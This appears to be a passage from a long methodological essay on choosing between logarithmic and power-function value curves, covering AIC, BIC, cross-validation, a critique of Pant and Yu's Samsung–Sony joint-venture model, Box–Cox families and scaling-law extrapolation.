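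Better data did more to distinguish the models than a different penalty did. In three more recent experiments on recall, each with 100 participants and many delays, ln L was 61 to 70 higher for the sum of exponentials than for the hyperbolic model, far more than either penalty for three extra constants. In two experiments on recognition, the differences were only 19 and 5.

Vandekerckhove and colleagues explain that, with enough data, BIC will identify the true model if it is among the candidates, while AIC is not guaranteed to. With limited data, there is evidence that AIC tends to favour models that are too complex and BIC models that are too simple. But when the logarithm and the power function have the same number of constants, their penalties are equal, so both criteria choose whichever form fits better. In the example above, they would choose the wrong form 40 per cent of the time.

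In simulations with other models, two forms with the same number of constants differed greatly in flexibility. Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, compared two models of how people combine evidence, such as what they see and what they hear. In one, people multiply the strengths of the two pieces of evidence, and in the other they average them. The researchers generated artificial data from each model and recorded how often three methods identified the model that had produced the data. Two of the methods, AIC and BIC, gave identical results.

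| Source of the data | Sample size | Correct with AIC or BIC | Correct with minimum description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging model | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| Averaging model | 150 | 83% | 100% |
| Multiplying model | 20 | 100% | 89% |
| Multiplying model | 150 | 100% | 100% |

The multiplying model was flexible enough to fit the averaging model's data, but the averaging model could not fit the multiplying model's data. The multiplying model could produce about 6,200 distinguishable patterns for each one the averaging model could produce. The third method, minimum description length, penalizes a model for this number of patterns as well as for its number of constants. It removed the errors on the averaging model's data but introduced some new ones on the multiplying model's data when samples were small.

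The extra penalty makes less difference when two models are about equally flexible. In a second comparison, between models of how people sort objects into categories, one could produce only about twice as many patterns as the other. With a sample size of 20, AIC and BIC selected the wrong model for 15 per cent of the simpler model's data sets, and minimum description length did so for 7 per cent. With a sample size of 150, the error rate was 1 per cent for all three methods.

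A Bayes factor also accounts for flexibility. It compares how probable the data are under each model, averaged over the values its constants might take. A form that could have fitted almost anything gets a low average, because most of its possible curves miss the data. The result depends on how plausible the modeller thought each value was beforehand. A modeller who allows power-function exponents from 0 to 3 will get a different Bayes factor from one who allows only 0 to 1, even with the same data and the same best-fitting curve.

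### Testing on data that the fit did not use

Cross-validation directly measures how much a form's flexibility harms its predictions on new data. A researcher might divide the data into ten parts, fit each form to nine of them, predict the tenth, and repeat until each part has been left out once. A form that fits the noise in nine parts will tend to predict the tenth badly.

But a small difference is hard to detect even with cross-validation. In the first example, with plenty of measurements between 1 and 10, the true power function has a typical prediction error of 0.2000, all of it noise, and the best logarithm has a typical error of 0.2002. On a single new measurement, the logarithm's squared error is larger by 0.0001 on average, but the standard deviation of this difference is 0.004, forty times as large. The researcher would need 1,600 new measurements for the average difference to equal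 its standard error, and 6,400 for it to be twice its standard error. In practice the uncertainty is often greater, because the ten fits share most of their data and so their errors are not independent.

A more serious limitation is that random splits test each form only on investments like those it was fitted to, so two forms can have almost equal validation errors but make very different forecasts outside that range. The offset logarithm would predict new measurements between 1 and 10 almost exactly as well as the true function does, but its prediction at 1,000 would be 23 per cent too low.

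A researcher can test extrapolation by leaving the largest investments out of the fit and comparing each curve's predictions with them. Suppose that several hundred measurements between 1 and 10 units fix each curve fairly precisely, and that the average of four measurements at 100 units has a standard error of 0.1. The logarithm's error of about 0.34 would then probably be visible. *EdgeBench* tested its curves this way, by holding back the later hours of work.

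A successful forecast from 10 to 100 units is only weak evidence about 1,000. The project might run out of customers at 200 units, which would make both forms badly wrong, and no way of splitting the existing data can test for that.

### Over-fitting the test itself

A researcher who compares enough forms will eventually find one that does well by luck. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that this can happen even when the score used to compare models is right on average. If the score varies a lot from sample to sample, part of the top model's lead will be due to chance. They argue that low variance in a score matters at least as much as a lack of bias.

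The size of the effect follows from the earlier table on keeping the best of many designs. If ten forms are equally good and random error gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average, or about 5 points too high with a hundred forms. Researchers can easily test many forms without noticing, because each choice of offset, scale parameter or range of exponents counts as another form.

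The researcher can estimate the winning form's performance fairly by testing it once on data not used to choose it. The choice itself may still be wrong if the scores were close. Cawley and Talbot studied cross-validation, but their conclusion covers any criterion that a modeller optimises on a limited sample. A modeller who adjusted a model to raise a total like the 60-point score in the Samsung–Sony case would face the same risk.

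### What a good fit leaves open

Which of two forms fits better can depend on the scale used to measure results. Navarro and colleagues used only experiments that recorded the proportion of correct answers. Some memory studies instead report how well people distinguish old items from new ones, and the same forgetting curve then leads to a different statistical model.

Which curve fits better can also depend on whether the researcher measures errors in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose two projects have true values of 10 and 1,000. One curve predicts 15 and 1,000, and another predicts 10 and 950. The first has the smaller total squared error, 25 against 2,500, but the second has the smaller percentage error, 5 per cent against 50 per cent. Many studies of research funding fit a curve to the logarithm of output, which roughly amounts to measuring percentage errors. Which kind of error matters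 depends on what the model is for, so the researcher cannot decide it by collecting more data.

A perfect fit does not show that more investment causes more value. Suppose an investment of a yields value k·√a, where k differs between firms, and each unit of investment costs 1. A firm that invests until marginal value equals this cost chooses a = k²/4.

| k | Investment | Value produced |
|---|---|---|
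| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 18 |

Value is exactly twice investment at every firm. A researcher who compared the firms would find a perfect fit to constant returns, although doubling the investment of any one firm would raise its value by only 41 per cent. The comparison would show constant returns for any exponent β between 0 and 1, because firms that invest this way always produce value equal to their investment divided by β.

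If the true function is k·ln(1+a), the comparison is even more misleading. Firms with k equal to 2, 10 and 100 invest 1, 9 and 99 units and produce 1.4, 23 and 461, so value per unit of investment rises from 1.4 to 4.7. Returns appear to increase, although they diminish at every firm. Data from thousands more firms would only make the estimate of the wrong curve more precise. To find the true curve, the researcher needs investment to vary for reasons unrelated to k, such as a lottery for grants.

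## What does the Samsung–Sony case show about choosing a form by validation score?

Researchers can rarely arrange a lottery for investment, so another approach is to put each form into a model of a known case and see which output is closer to what happened. Pant and Yu did this for S-LCD, the company through which Samsung and Sony jointly made large LCD panels from 2004 to 2011. The two firms competed to sell televisions, but each needed something from the other. Samsung could make large panels at a scale that Sony could not, and Sony brought about $2 billion in capital, guaranteed demand for panels and a premium brand.

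### The model

Let a₁ be Samsung's investment and a₂ Sony's. Together the firms create a value of

v(a₁) + v(a₂) + γ·√(a₁·a₂).

Here v(a) is either a^0.75 or 20·ln(1+a), and each firm keeps the v(a) that it produces. The last term is the synergy, the extra value from working together. It is zero if either firm invests nothing, and γ sets its strength. The firms divide the synergy in fixed shares α, which Pant and Yu put at 0.55 for Samsung and 0.45 for Sony. Samsung owned half of the venture plus one share. A firm that starts with e_i therefore has a payoff of

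π_i = e_i − a_i + v(a_i) + α_i·γ·√(a₁·a₂).

Each firm also gives some weight, D, to its partner's payoff, because it cannot reach its own goals unless the partner succeeds. Samsung maximises π₁ + D₁₂·π₂, and Sony maximises π₂ + D₂₁·π₁.

To estimate D, Pant and Yu listed what each firm needed from the other and judged how important each item was and how hard it would be to replace. They rated Sony's need for panels 0.5 for importance and 1.0 for difficulty of replacement, because there was no alternative supplier. They rated its need for production expertise 0.4 for importance and 0.9 for difficulty of replacement, because there were few alternatives. Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is therefore 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86. The same method gives 0.64 for Samsung's weight on Sony's payoff.

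### Three sets of scores

Pant and Yu solved the model for its Nash equilibrium under each value function and scored the results out of 60. The paper has had three versions, and the scores changed each time.

| Version of the paper | Logarithm | Power function | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (October 2025) | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Second | 59 | 55 | 4 |
| Third (December 2025) | 58 | 46 | 12 |

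In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, published in May 2026, Pant and Yu give the Samsung–Sony case a score of 59 and cite "qualitative fit" as their reason for preferring the logarithm. The venture had ended long before any of these versions appeared, so the scores changed because the model or the scoring changed.

These are the simulated investments behind the December scores, in the model's own units:

| Value function | γ | Baseline investment | Investment with cooperation | Rise |
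|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20·ln(1+a) | 0.65 | 19.0 | 26.87 | 41% |
| a^0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 166% |

According to the December version, a good result should have a baseline investment between 20 and 60, which cooperation should raise by 20 to 100 per cent and competitive pressure should reduce by 5 to 25 per cent. The logarithm's baseline of 19.0 is just below the first range, and the power function's 0.32 is far below it.

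A high score does not seem to come from meeting the stated ranges. In the October version, the power function's results met all three ranges and the logarithm's missed two, yet the logarithm scored 15 points higher. In the December version, Pant and Yu also tried 25·ln(1+a). Its baseline of 24 is inside the range and its predicted rise is about the same as for 20·ln(1+a), but they still preferred θ = 20.

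Pant and Yu attribute the 12-point difference in December mainly to the power function's excessive rise of 166 per cent. The documentation for their software, *Value Creation & Complementarity*, breaks down part of the score. The logarithm gets 16 out of 16 points for historical alignment and the power function gets 12, which accounts for only 4 points of the difference. It is also hard to see why the power function gets three quarters of these points when, according to the paper, none of its simulated rises fell within the realistic range.

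### Where 41 and 166 per cent come from

A short calculation reproduces both results. Suppose that the two firms invest equal amounts. One more unit from either firm then adds γ/2 to the synergy. The firm that invests it receives its own share of this gain and also values its partner's share, with weight D. The synergy therefore works like a subsidy that pays a fraction

s = (γ/2)·(α_i + D_ij·α_j)

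of the cost of each unit, and the firm invests until v'(a) = 1 − s.

The expression in brackets is 0.55 + 0.64 × 0.45 = 0.84 for Samsung and 0.45 + 0.86 × 0.55 = 0.92 for Sony. The average is 0.88, so s is about 0.44·γ. Solving for investment gives

a = 20/(1 − s) − 1 for the logarithm,

a = (0.75/(1 − s))^4 for the power function.

Without synergy (s = 0), the baseline is 20 − 1 = 19 for the logarithm and 0.75^4 = 0.32 for the power function, as in the paper. With synergy, the logarithm rises 42 per cent to 27.0 at γ = 0.65, and the power function rises 170 per cent to 0.85 at γ = 0.5.

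The small remaining differences come from details of the calculation. Solving the two firms' conditions separately reproduces the published 26.87 and 0.84 exactly if Sony's share of the synergy is 0.55 and the weights D are 0.86 and 0.64. The paper assigns 0.55 to Samsung and describes the simulations as using rounded weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Neither discrepancy changes the results much.

Investment rises so much under the power function because of its exponent. Under an isoelastic function, a subsidy of s multiplies investment by (1 − s)^(−1/σ), and σ is 0.25 for a^0.75, so even a 22 per cent subsidy multiplies investment by (1/0.78)^4, or 2.7. The offset logarithm's σ is about 0.95 at 19 units, so investment under it rises roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − s).

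### A power function that passes

A power function with a lower exponent avoids the problem. With β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, the predicted rise is

(1/0.78)^(1/0.75) − 1 = 39 per cent,

almost the same as the logarithm's. A scale parameter k can then set the baseline to any level. The logarithm already had one, since Pant and Yu tried five values of θ and kept the one with the highest score, but they left the power function's k at 1.

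| Value function | γ | Baseline investment | Investment with synergy | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20·ln(1+a) | 0.65 | 19.0 | 27.0 | 42% |
| a^0.75 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 170% |
| 2.78·a^0.75 | 0.50 | 19.0 | 51.3 | 170% |
| 36.4·a^0.25 | 0.50 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 39% |

It would be hard to separate the first row from the last using any score based on baseline investment and the size of the rise. The Samsung–Sony test therefore compared a σ of about 0.95 with a σ of 0.25, not the logarithm with power functions in general.

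Pant and Yu chose 0.75 after testing six exponents between 0.5 and 0.9. They judged the exponents on how well investment correlated with total value, how easy the exponent was to interpret, and how stable the results were across scales. None of these criteria involves Samsung or Sony. Even the lowest exponent they tested, 0.5, would have given a rise of 64 per cent at γ = 0.5, which is within the 20–100 per cent range.

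Lowering γ to about 0.19 would also have worked, because it gives a rise of 41 per cent with a^0.75. But Pant and Yu report that the power function scored highest at γ = 0.5, so other parts of the score must have outweighed the gain in realism.

### What the historical record would need to contain

The December version has three different standards for a realistic rise. The scoring description gives 20 to 100 per cent. Elsewhere, Pant and Yu write that the documented range for S-LCD is 15 to 50 per cent, and penalise rises above 80 per cent. They attribute the narrower range to "industry analyses" of how joint ventures increase production, but cite no particular analysis for any of the three.

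The choice of range matters a great deal. A power function with β = 0.5 passes under the first and fails under the second.

The ranges also measure something different from the simulated rise. Pant and Yu link the ranges to increases in production after a joint venture begins, which depend on how quickly a new factory reaches full output. The simulated rise compares an equilibrium with synergy to one without, so it depends on what Samsung and Sony would have invested without synergy, which nobody observed. A venture could easily double its output in two years even if synergy had raised the partners' investment by only 10 per cent.

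Even if historians established that synergy raised investment by 41 per cent, that single figure would be weak evidence about the form. A modeller who also knew γ, α and D could solve for the σ that produces this rise, but would need at least one more observation, at a different level of investment or synergy, to find out whether σ stays the same as investment grows.

Pant and Yu do cite another historical figure that could have tested the model. They report that the venture created 30 to 40 per cent more value than the two firms could have created separately at similar levels of investment, again without naming the analyses. In the model, this percentage is the synergy divided by the firms' individual value:

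γ·a / (2·v(a)).

With the logarithm, γ = 0.65 and an investment of 26.87, the synergy is 17.5 and the individual value is 133, so the venture adds 13 per cent to the individual value. Pant and Yu write that this γ suggests 30 to 35 per cent. With the power function and γ = 0.5, the venture adds 24 per cent, which is closer to the historical figure.

Suppose that one chooses γ to make the synergy add 30 per cent:

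| Value function | γ needed | Predicted rise in investment |
|---|---|---|
| 20·ln(1+a) | 1.14 | 105% |
| a^0.75 | 0.59 | 234% |

Both rises are now outside all of the paper's ranges, although the logarithm's is only just outside the widest one. Changing the exponent does not help, because with these values of α and D, a power function can add at most about 13 per cent to value if investment rises by at most 50 per cent, whatever its β and k. If both historical figures are right, the error is probably in another part of the model, such as the synergy term or the weights D.

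### What 22,000 simulations add

Pant and Yu support the December scores with more than 22,000 simulated trials. In one set of 2,000, they varied the model's parameters at random by up to 15 per cent, and the logarithm scored higher in every trial. They report a p-value below 0.001 and a Cohen's d of 9.87. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, and researchers usually call 0.8 large.

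Every trial solves the same equations and scores the result against the same ranges, so the trials test only whether the logarithm would still score higher if Pant and Yu had misjudged the parameters somewhat. It clearly would. With γ 15 per cent lower, the power function still predicts a rise of 129 per cent. Moderate changes to the other inputs do not move β from 0.75 to 0.25, so the power function keeps failing for the same reason.

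The statistics depend on choices unrelated to the venture. Researchers can make the p-value as small as they like by running more simulations. Cohen's d depends on how much random variation they add. An average difference of about 12 points and a d of 9.87 imply a typical spread of about 1.2 points, and halving that spread would double d. Pant and Yu report a d of 13.99 for their first stage of trials and 9.87 for the second, though both stages use the same historical evidence. In their five-fold cross-validation, they held out simulated trials rather than observations of real firms.

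The logarithm also did better in all 12 cases that Pant and Yu simulated. Besides S-LCD, these include supply-chain partnerships, research consortia and pairs of firms that don't depend on each other. Most are types of relationship rather than particular ventures, so they have no investment record to compare with the model's output.

The paper reports that the logarithm's rise stayed within the realistic range in all 22,000 trials. This is hard to reconcile with the equations, because some trials varied the parameters by up to 30 per cent. Raising γ alone by that much increases the logarithm's rise from 42 to 62 per cent, which is above the 50 per cent limit but below 80 per cent.

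Pant and Yu also tested whether the power function's result depends on the firms' starting funds, e. They varied e from 10 to 200, and the rise stayed at about 166 per cent. This is what we should expect, because e is a constant in a firm's payoff and cannot affect its choice unless the firm runs out of money. Here a firm was investing less than one unit, well below the smallest e tested.

### Reported effects that the equations do not produce

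Pant and Yu claim more broadly that the model's main predictions hold under both forms. In one experiment, they removed the synergy (γ = 0) to isolate the effect of dependence and raised D from 0 to 0.9. They report that investment increased by 57 per cent under the power function and 52 per cent under the logarithm, and treat this similarity as a sign of robustness.

With γ = 0, however, D has no effect in the stated equations. The partner's payoff is then

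π_j = e_j − a_j + v(a_j),

which does not contain a_i. A firm may care a lot about its partner's payoff, but it has no way of changing it, so it invests the same amount whatever D is. The formula for s gives the same answer, since γ multiplies the whole expression.

Using a positive γ by mistake would not by itself explain both figures, because no single value produces them both. With equal shares, a γ of about 0.42 gives the 57 per cent increase for the power function but an increase of only about 12 per cent for the logarithm. A γ of about 1.08 gives the 52 per cent increase for the logarithm, but the power function's investment then rises fivefold.

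A second experiment raised γ from 0 to 2 with D fixed at 0.3. Pant and Yu report that total value grew by 120 per cent under the power function and 115 per cent under the logarithm. With equal shares, s reaches 0.65, and the equations give these results:

| | Logarithm | Power function |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by each firm at γ = 0 | 19.0 | 0.32 |
| Investment by each firm at γ = 2 | 56.1 | 21.1 |
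| Total value at γ = 0 | 120 | 0.84 |
| Total value at γ = 2 | 274 | 61.8 |
| Growth in total value | 129% | about 7,200% |

The logarithm's figure is close to the published one, but the power function's is about sixty times as large. The larger figure fits better with another passage in the paper, which says that Pant and Yu limited their Samsung–Sony tests of the power function to γ of 1 or less because higher values raised investment by more than 600 per cent.

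Pant and Yu also consider what would have happened if Sony had found a second panel supplier. In that case, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff falls from 0.86 to 0.61, and its share of the synergy rises from 0.45 to 0.51. They report that Sony's investment would rise from 22.9 to 25.3 units under the logarithm, because Sony captures more value, while Samsung's would fall from 22.9 to 21.4.

Under the stated equations, Sony's investment falls from about 27.4 to 26.1 units, and Samsung's from 26.6 to 26.2. Sony invests less because its total interest in the synergy drops from 0.92 to 0.51 + 0.61 × 0.49 = 0.81. Its own share grows, but that adds less than Sony loses by caring less about Samsung's share. The published starting point of 22.9 also conflicts with the 26.87 that the paper gives for the same θ and γ. The equations give 22.9 if the firms split the synergy equally and D is zero.

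This error matters more in practice than the others. A firm that used the model to decide whether to look for a second supplier would get the wrong sign for its own investment, and the mistake has nothing to do with the choice between a logarithm and a power.

### What both forms agree on

Pant and Yu are right that the two forms agree on the direction of the main effects. A larger s raises investment for any value function with diminishing returns, and s increases with both γ and D when the other inputs stay fixed and γ is above zero. This can be shown without simulations, and it holds for many functions that Pant and Yu did not test.

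The two forms agree on the direction of the effects but not on their size. When equal partners with γ = 0.5 go from ignoring each other's payoff to giving it a weight of 0.9, investment rises by about 15 per cent under 20·ln(1+a) and by about 73 per cent under a^0.75. A modeller who only wants to know whether dependence encourages investment can use either form, but the choice matters if the modeller needs to know how much investment rises, for example to judge whether a joint venture needs another factory.

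Their advice is more cautious than the scores might suggest, and they do not claim that the logarithm is better everywhere. They treat the power function as the default because of its history in economics. They recommend choosing a form based on the industry and any available data, and suggest running both when data are scarce. The documentation recommends the logarithm for manufacturing ventures, either form for platforms such as app stores, and both for sensitivity analysis.

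The argument from the industry is that basic manufacturing capability was very valuable to S-LCD, while each further expansion of capacity added less value, but always some. This is a plausible description of a panel factory, and it gives a reason to expect a σ higher than 0.25. But it fits 36.4·a^0.25 just as well as 20·ln(1+a). It also leaves out the large fixed cost of building the factory, which neither function can represent.

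Under the logarithm, investment is 20/(1 − s) − 1, which grows without limit as s approaches 1. With the Samsung–Sony values, this happens when γ is about 2.3, the same value as under the power function. The logarithm therefore doesn't avoid runaway predictions through "bounded growth", as the documentation claims. Its predictions are smaller than the power function's at moderate values of γ because its σ is higher.

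### From one case to twenty simulations

The choice made for S-LCD now affects a much larger project, Coopetition-Gym, which is Pant and Yu's package for training AI agents. All twenty of its simulated relationships use 20·ln(1+a) by default, with γ = 0.65 unless a particular simulation overrides it. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on the package and compared their performance.

Besides Samsung–Sony, three other simulations represent real cases: the alliance between Renault and Nissan (49 points out of 60), the volunteers who develop the Apache web server (52 out of 60) and Apple's App Store (48 out of 55). The results table gives one score for each case and none for a rival value function, so it can't be used to compare the forms further. Pant and Yu fairly describe all four cases, including Samsung–Sony, as "existence proofs" that their equations can be calibrated to documented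 relationships, and not as predictions.

The package's main purpose is to test how agents' behaviour depends on their rewards. An agent's reward is its own payoff in the private setting and the average of everyone's payoffs in the cooperative setting. The form of the value function strongly influences how much this difference matters.

For two agents with the payoffs described above, equal shares and γ = 0.65, s is 0.65/4, or about 0.16, under the private reward. Under the cooperative reward, each agent counts the whole synergy, so s doubles to about 0.33. At equilibrium, switching from private to cooperative rewards increases investment by 25 per cent with 20·ln(1+a) and by 137 per cent with a^0.75. Pant and Yu offer the power function because they think a benchmark should not favour one form, but they ran their published experiments with the logarithm. Someone who repeated them with a^0.75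 might find that the reward setting matters much more.

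## How should a modeller choose a form and test the choice?

The Samsung–Sony scores came from comparing a logarithm with an adjustable scale to a power function without one, so they could not show which values of σ fit the case. A better procedure is to give both forms the same freedom, test them on the largest investments available, and then check whether the remaining uncertainty changes the decision.

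### Start with the process and the range

The modeller should first ask how the project turns resources into value, since features such as the spread of difficulties in a research field can determine σ. *An Analysis of Transformations* (Box and Cox, 1964) advises that a model meant for a wide range should behave correctly as its inputs approach zero or infinity. Even without data near either extreme, a firm can often say whether investing nothing produces nothing, or whether the market has a limit.

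The modeller also needs to know how far the decision reaches beyond the data. Suppose that two isoelastic curves have the same marginal value at the largest observed investment, and that their σs differ by Δ. At R times that investment, their marginal values differ by a factor of

R^Δ.

For the logarithm and the square root, Δ is 0.5. The factor is 1.1 for a 20 per cent expansion, 3.2 for a tenfold expansion and 10 for a hundredfold one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same effect in forecasts of AI models' error, where uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast is from the data.

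Ecologists face a similar choice when they model how the number of species grows with the area surveyed. In *Potential Global-Local Inconsistency in Species-Area Relationships Fitting*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in simulations that the logarithm and the power function both fitted well over the range of areas that people usually sample, but that neither had the right shape over a much wider range.

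### Put both forms in one family

Instead of choosing between two formulas, the modeller can estimate σ in a family that contains both:

v(a) = B·((1 + a/c)^λ − 1)/λ.

Here B sets the scale, c is the natural unit of investment, and λ determines how quickly returns diminish. Every member is zero at zero investment. Differentiating twice gives

σ = (1 − λ)·a/(a + c),

which approaches 1 − λ when a is much larger than c.

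| λ | c | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Straight line |
| 0.5 | Close to zero | Square root |
| 0 | Any | Offset logarithm, B·ln(1 + a/c) |
| −1 | Any | B·a/(a + c), which has a ceiling at B |

If the project would produce something without the investment, the modeller can add a constant to each function. The logarithm and the power function can then be adjusted with the same scale and offsets, so neither can perform better just because the modeller adjusted it more.

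### Estimating the exponent

Statisticians call the isoelastic formula the Box–Cox transformation. Box and Cox applied it to the outcome of an experiment, while a value function applies it to the input. The manual for Stata, a statistics package, describes both versions.

For the input version, with c set to zero for simplicity, the modeller picks a trial value of λ, calculates (a^λ − 1)/λ for every investment, and fits a straight line to the results by least squares. This gives a sum of squared errors, S(λ). Repeating the calculation for many values of λ shows which one has the smallest sum. If there are n measurements with normally distributed errors, an approximate 95 per cent interval contains every λ for which

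(n/2)·ln(S(λ)/S_min) < 1.92.

With 100 measurements, that means every λ whose sum of squared errors is within about 4 per cent of the smallest.

When λ transforms the outcome instead, it also changes the units of the errors, so the sums are not directly comparable. Box and Cox correct for this with a factor based on the geometric mean of the outcomes. In one of their examples, the outcome is the number of loadings it took to break each of 27 yarn samples. The best λ was −0.06, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.06, so Box and Cox used a logarithm (λ = 0), which they already had physical reasons to expect. In another, on the survival times of poisoned animals, the interval ran from −1.13 to −0.37 and excluded the logarithm.

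The yarn interval was narrow partly because Box and Cox assumed that a simple linear model would hold after the transformation. When they also allowed curved effects, the interval widened to between −0.48 and 0.13. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Box–Cox transformation* adds that outliers can strongly influence the estimate, and that analysts often treat the estimated λ as if it were the true value.

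The earlier example, in which value follows a^0.2, shows why the interval matters. The table assumes 100 measurements with the same random error as before and a best estimate equal to the true σ of 0.8.

| Range of investments | Approximate 95% interval for σ | Forecasts for 1,000 units at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0 to 1.6 | 67 and 1.7 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 5.0 and 3.3 |

The true value at 1,000 units is 3.98. With data from 1 to 10 units, the researcher cannot rule out constant returns or a ceiling, and reporting only which form fits better would hide this uncertainty. Estimating c as well would widen the interval further.

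The modeller should report B and λ together, because the meaning of B depends on λ. In the first row, the fitted marginal value at one unit is 0.07 at one end of the interval and 0.46 at the other, although the two curves give nearly the same value at three units. *Box–Cox Transformations in Linear Models* (2002) reports a similar pattern, in which the estimated slope and random error varied greatly across plausible values of λ but their ratio changed modestly.

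Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, recommend reporting forecasts from every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one. They studied scaling laws, which predict an AI model's error from resources such as computing and data. In an artificial example, two curves scored within 1 per cent of the best possible fit, but when extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the computing needed to reach a given error differed 75-fold. On four real data sets, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's curve differed 14-fold to 146-fold, partly because the standard method had not found the best fit.

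### When to include a ceiling

A modeller should include a form with a ceiling in the comparison whenever the process has a limit, such as a maximum test score, a fixed number of customers or a probability that cannot exceed 1. Such a form is also worth adding if the largest projects fall consistently below both fitted curves, or if the interval for σ extends well above 1.

Leaving out a limit can badly distort the exponent. Suppose an error rate is 1 + 2·a^(−0.5), which never falls below 1. It falls from 3 at a = 1 to 1.2 at a = 100. A plain power function through those two points has an exponent of −0.20 instead of −0.5. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that ignoring such a limit can easily cause researchers to underestimate exponents by more than a factor of two.

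A modeller should test for a ceiling rather than assume one. Dengler, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *Species–area relationships in continuous vegetation*, compared several curves relating the number of plant species to area. They used 2,057 series of plots, mostly in grassland, ranging from 1 square centimetre to 1,024 square metres. The power function did best overall, and B·a/(a + c), the form with a ceiling, did poorly, although some ecologists had believed that the number of species in a community levels off above a certain "minimal area".

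The choice of form also depends on what the input measures. *Which function describes the species area relationship best* (2009) distinguishes surveys of increasingly large areas, where the species count has no ceiling, from repeated samples of one area, where the count approaches the total number of species living there. Similarly, a firm that spends more on advertising in one city may approach a limit that it would not meet by expanding to new cities.

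The family above still cannot represent a project that produces little until it has covered a large fixed cost. For such a project, the modeller needs to add a fixed-cost term or use an S-shaped curve.

### Hold out the largest investments

Before looking at any results, the modeller should write down which investments to hold out, how to measure errors, and how large a difference would be decisive. Otherwise the modeller can easily revise these criteria afterwards. The Samsung–Sony scores changed with each version of the paper.

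A modeller should hold out the largest investments rather than a random sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a useful scaling law predicts held-out results at the scale where people will make decisions.

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) selected curves in this way in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. In one example, they trained an image-recognition model on up to 500 million images and fitted a power function with a floor to its error rate. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 almost overlapped on these data. An exponent of −0.24 fitted the data best, but −0.40 best predicted the error rate for one to two billion images.

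They then compared four forms, usually by fitting each to the lower half of the range and testing it on the upper half. The table shows the typical prediction errors for five translation models when the training data doubled.

| Form | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Power function | 17–26% |
| Power function with a floor | 1.3–5.6% |
| New form, which also allows slow progress at first | 1.0–3.0% |

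Most of the gain came from adding the floor. The new form also gave the best predictions on more than 70 per cent of 72 image-recognition tasks. But a test of this kind can only find the best of the forms it includes. A month later, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) introduced a more flexible form that was best on 69 per cent of the paper's image tasks and 75 per cent of its language tasks.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) added one exponent to a standard scaling law, creating a single family in which the standard law is the case where the exponent equals 1. They then tested both laws on large runs held out from the fitting. On their own data, the standard and extended laws fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the variation within the fitted range. On held-out runs with about ten times as much computing, the standard law's average error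 was 5.2 per cent and the extended law's was 0.7 per cent. The extra exponent made little difference on a second data set, where the errors were 2.5 and 2.3 per cent.

The test should reach as far beyond the fitted data as the decision does, if possible.

### Check the decision as well as the forecast

A modeller can fit curves that predict the value of two projects quite well and still choose the wrong project. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two ways of training a model, one of which overtakes the other as computing increases. Fitted power laws put the crossover between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, a measure of total computing, but it came between 200 and 300. Both curves followed the overall trend, but they were so close together that modest errors could move the crossover a long way.

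For an investment decision, take the two value functions

ln x and 2·(√x − 1).

The functions ln x and 2(√x − 1) are both 0 at x = 1 and have a slope of 1 there, so data from close to one unit cannot distinguish them. Their marginal values are 1/x and 1/√x, which are 0.01 and 0.1 at 100 units. If each further unit costs 0.1, a firm should invest 10 units under the logarithm and 100 under the square root.

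One response is to average the two functions, weighting each by how likely it seems. With equal weights, the marginal value at 100 units is

(0.01 + 0.1)/2 = 0.055.

The square root supplies 91 per cent of this total, and 99 per cent at 10,000 units. The average's σ falls from 0.75 at one unit to 0.55 at 100 and 0.505 at 10,000, so at large scale the average behaves almost exactly like the square root. Even with a weight of only 10 per cent, the square root would supply just over half of the marginal value at 100 units.

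The averaging is correct, because if there is a real chance that returns diminish slowly, most of the expected benefit of a very large investment comes from that possibility. However, the answer then depends heavily on the weights, and data from around one unit provide little evidence about what they should be. Averaging the exponents instead does not avoid the problem. It gives a curve with σ = 0.75 and a marginal value of 0.032 at 100 units, which is not the expected marginal value under either set of beliefs.

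The firm can also choose an investment that does tolerably well under both forms. Its regret is the difference between its net gain and the most it could have gained had it known the true form. The table shows the results at a cost of 0.1 per unit.

| Investment | Net gain if logarithmic | Net gain if square root | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (best for the logarithm) | 1.30 | 3.32 | 4.68 |
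| 34 (best for the equal average) | 0.11 | 6.28 | 1.72 |
| 38 (smallest possible regret) | −0.17 | 6.53 | 1.47 |
| 100 (best for the square root) | −5.39 | 8.00 | 6.70 |

Averaging and minimising regret give similar answers here, and both are much safer than committing to one form. They differ when the modeller adds an unlikely third form, such as (x^0.75 − 1)/0.75, which also has a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at one unit. If this form has a weight of 1 per cent, averaging gives an investment of 36 units. But minimising regret raises the investment from 38 to about 1,600 units, because this method doesn't account for how unlikely a form is. Whether its answer is reasonable therefore depends on which forms the modeller includes.

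A firm that can invest in stages may not have to use either rule. It could first invest 10 units, for which the logarithm predicts a value of 2.3 and the square root predicts 4.3, and invest more only if the result is close to 4.3. If returns turn out to be logarithmic, it can stop there, because 10 units is the best investment in that case.

### When the simpler form is good enough

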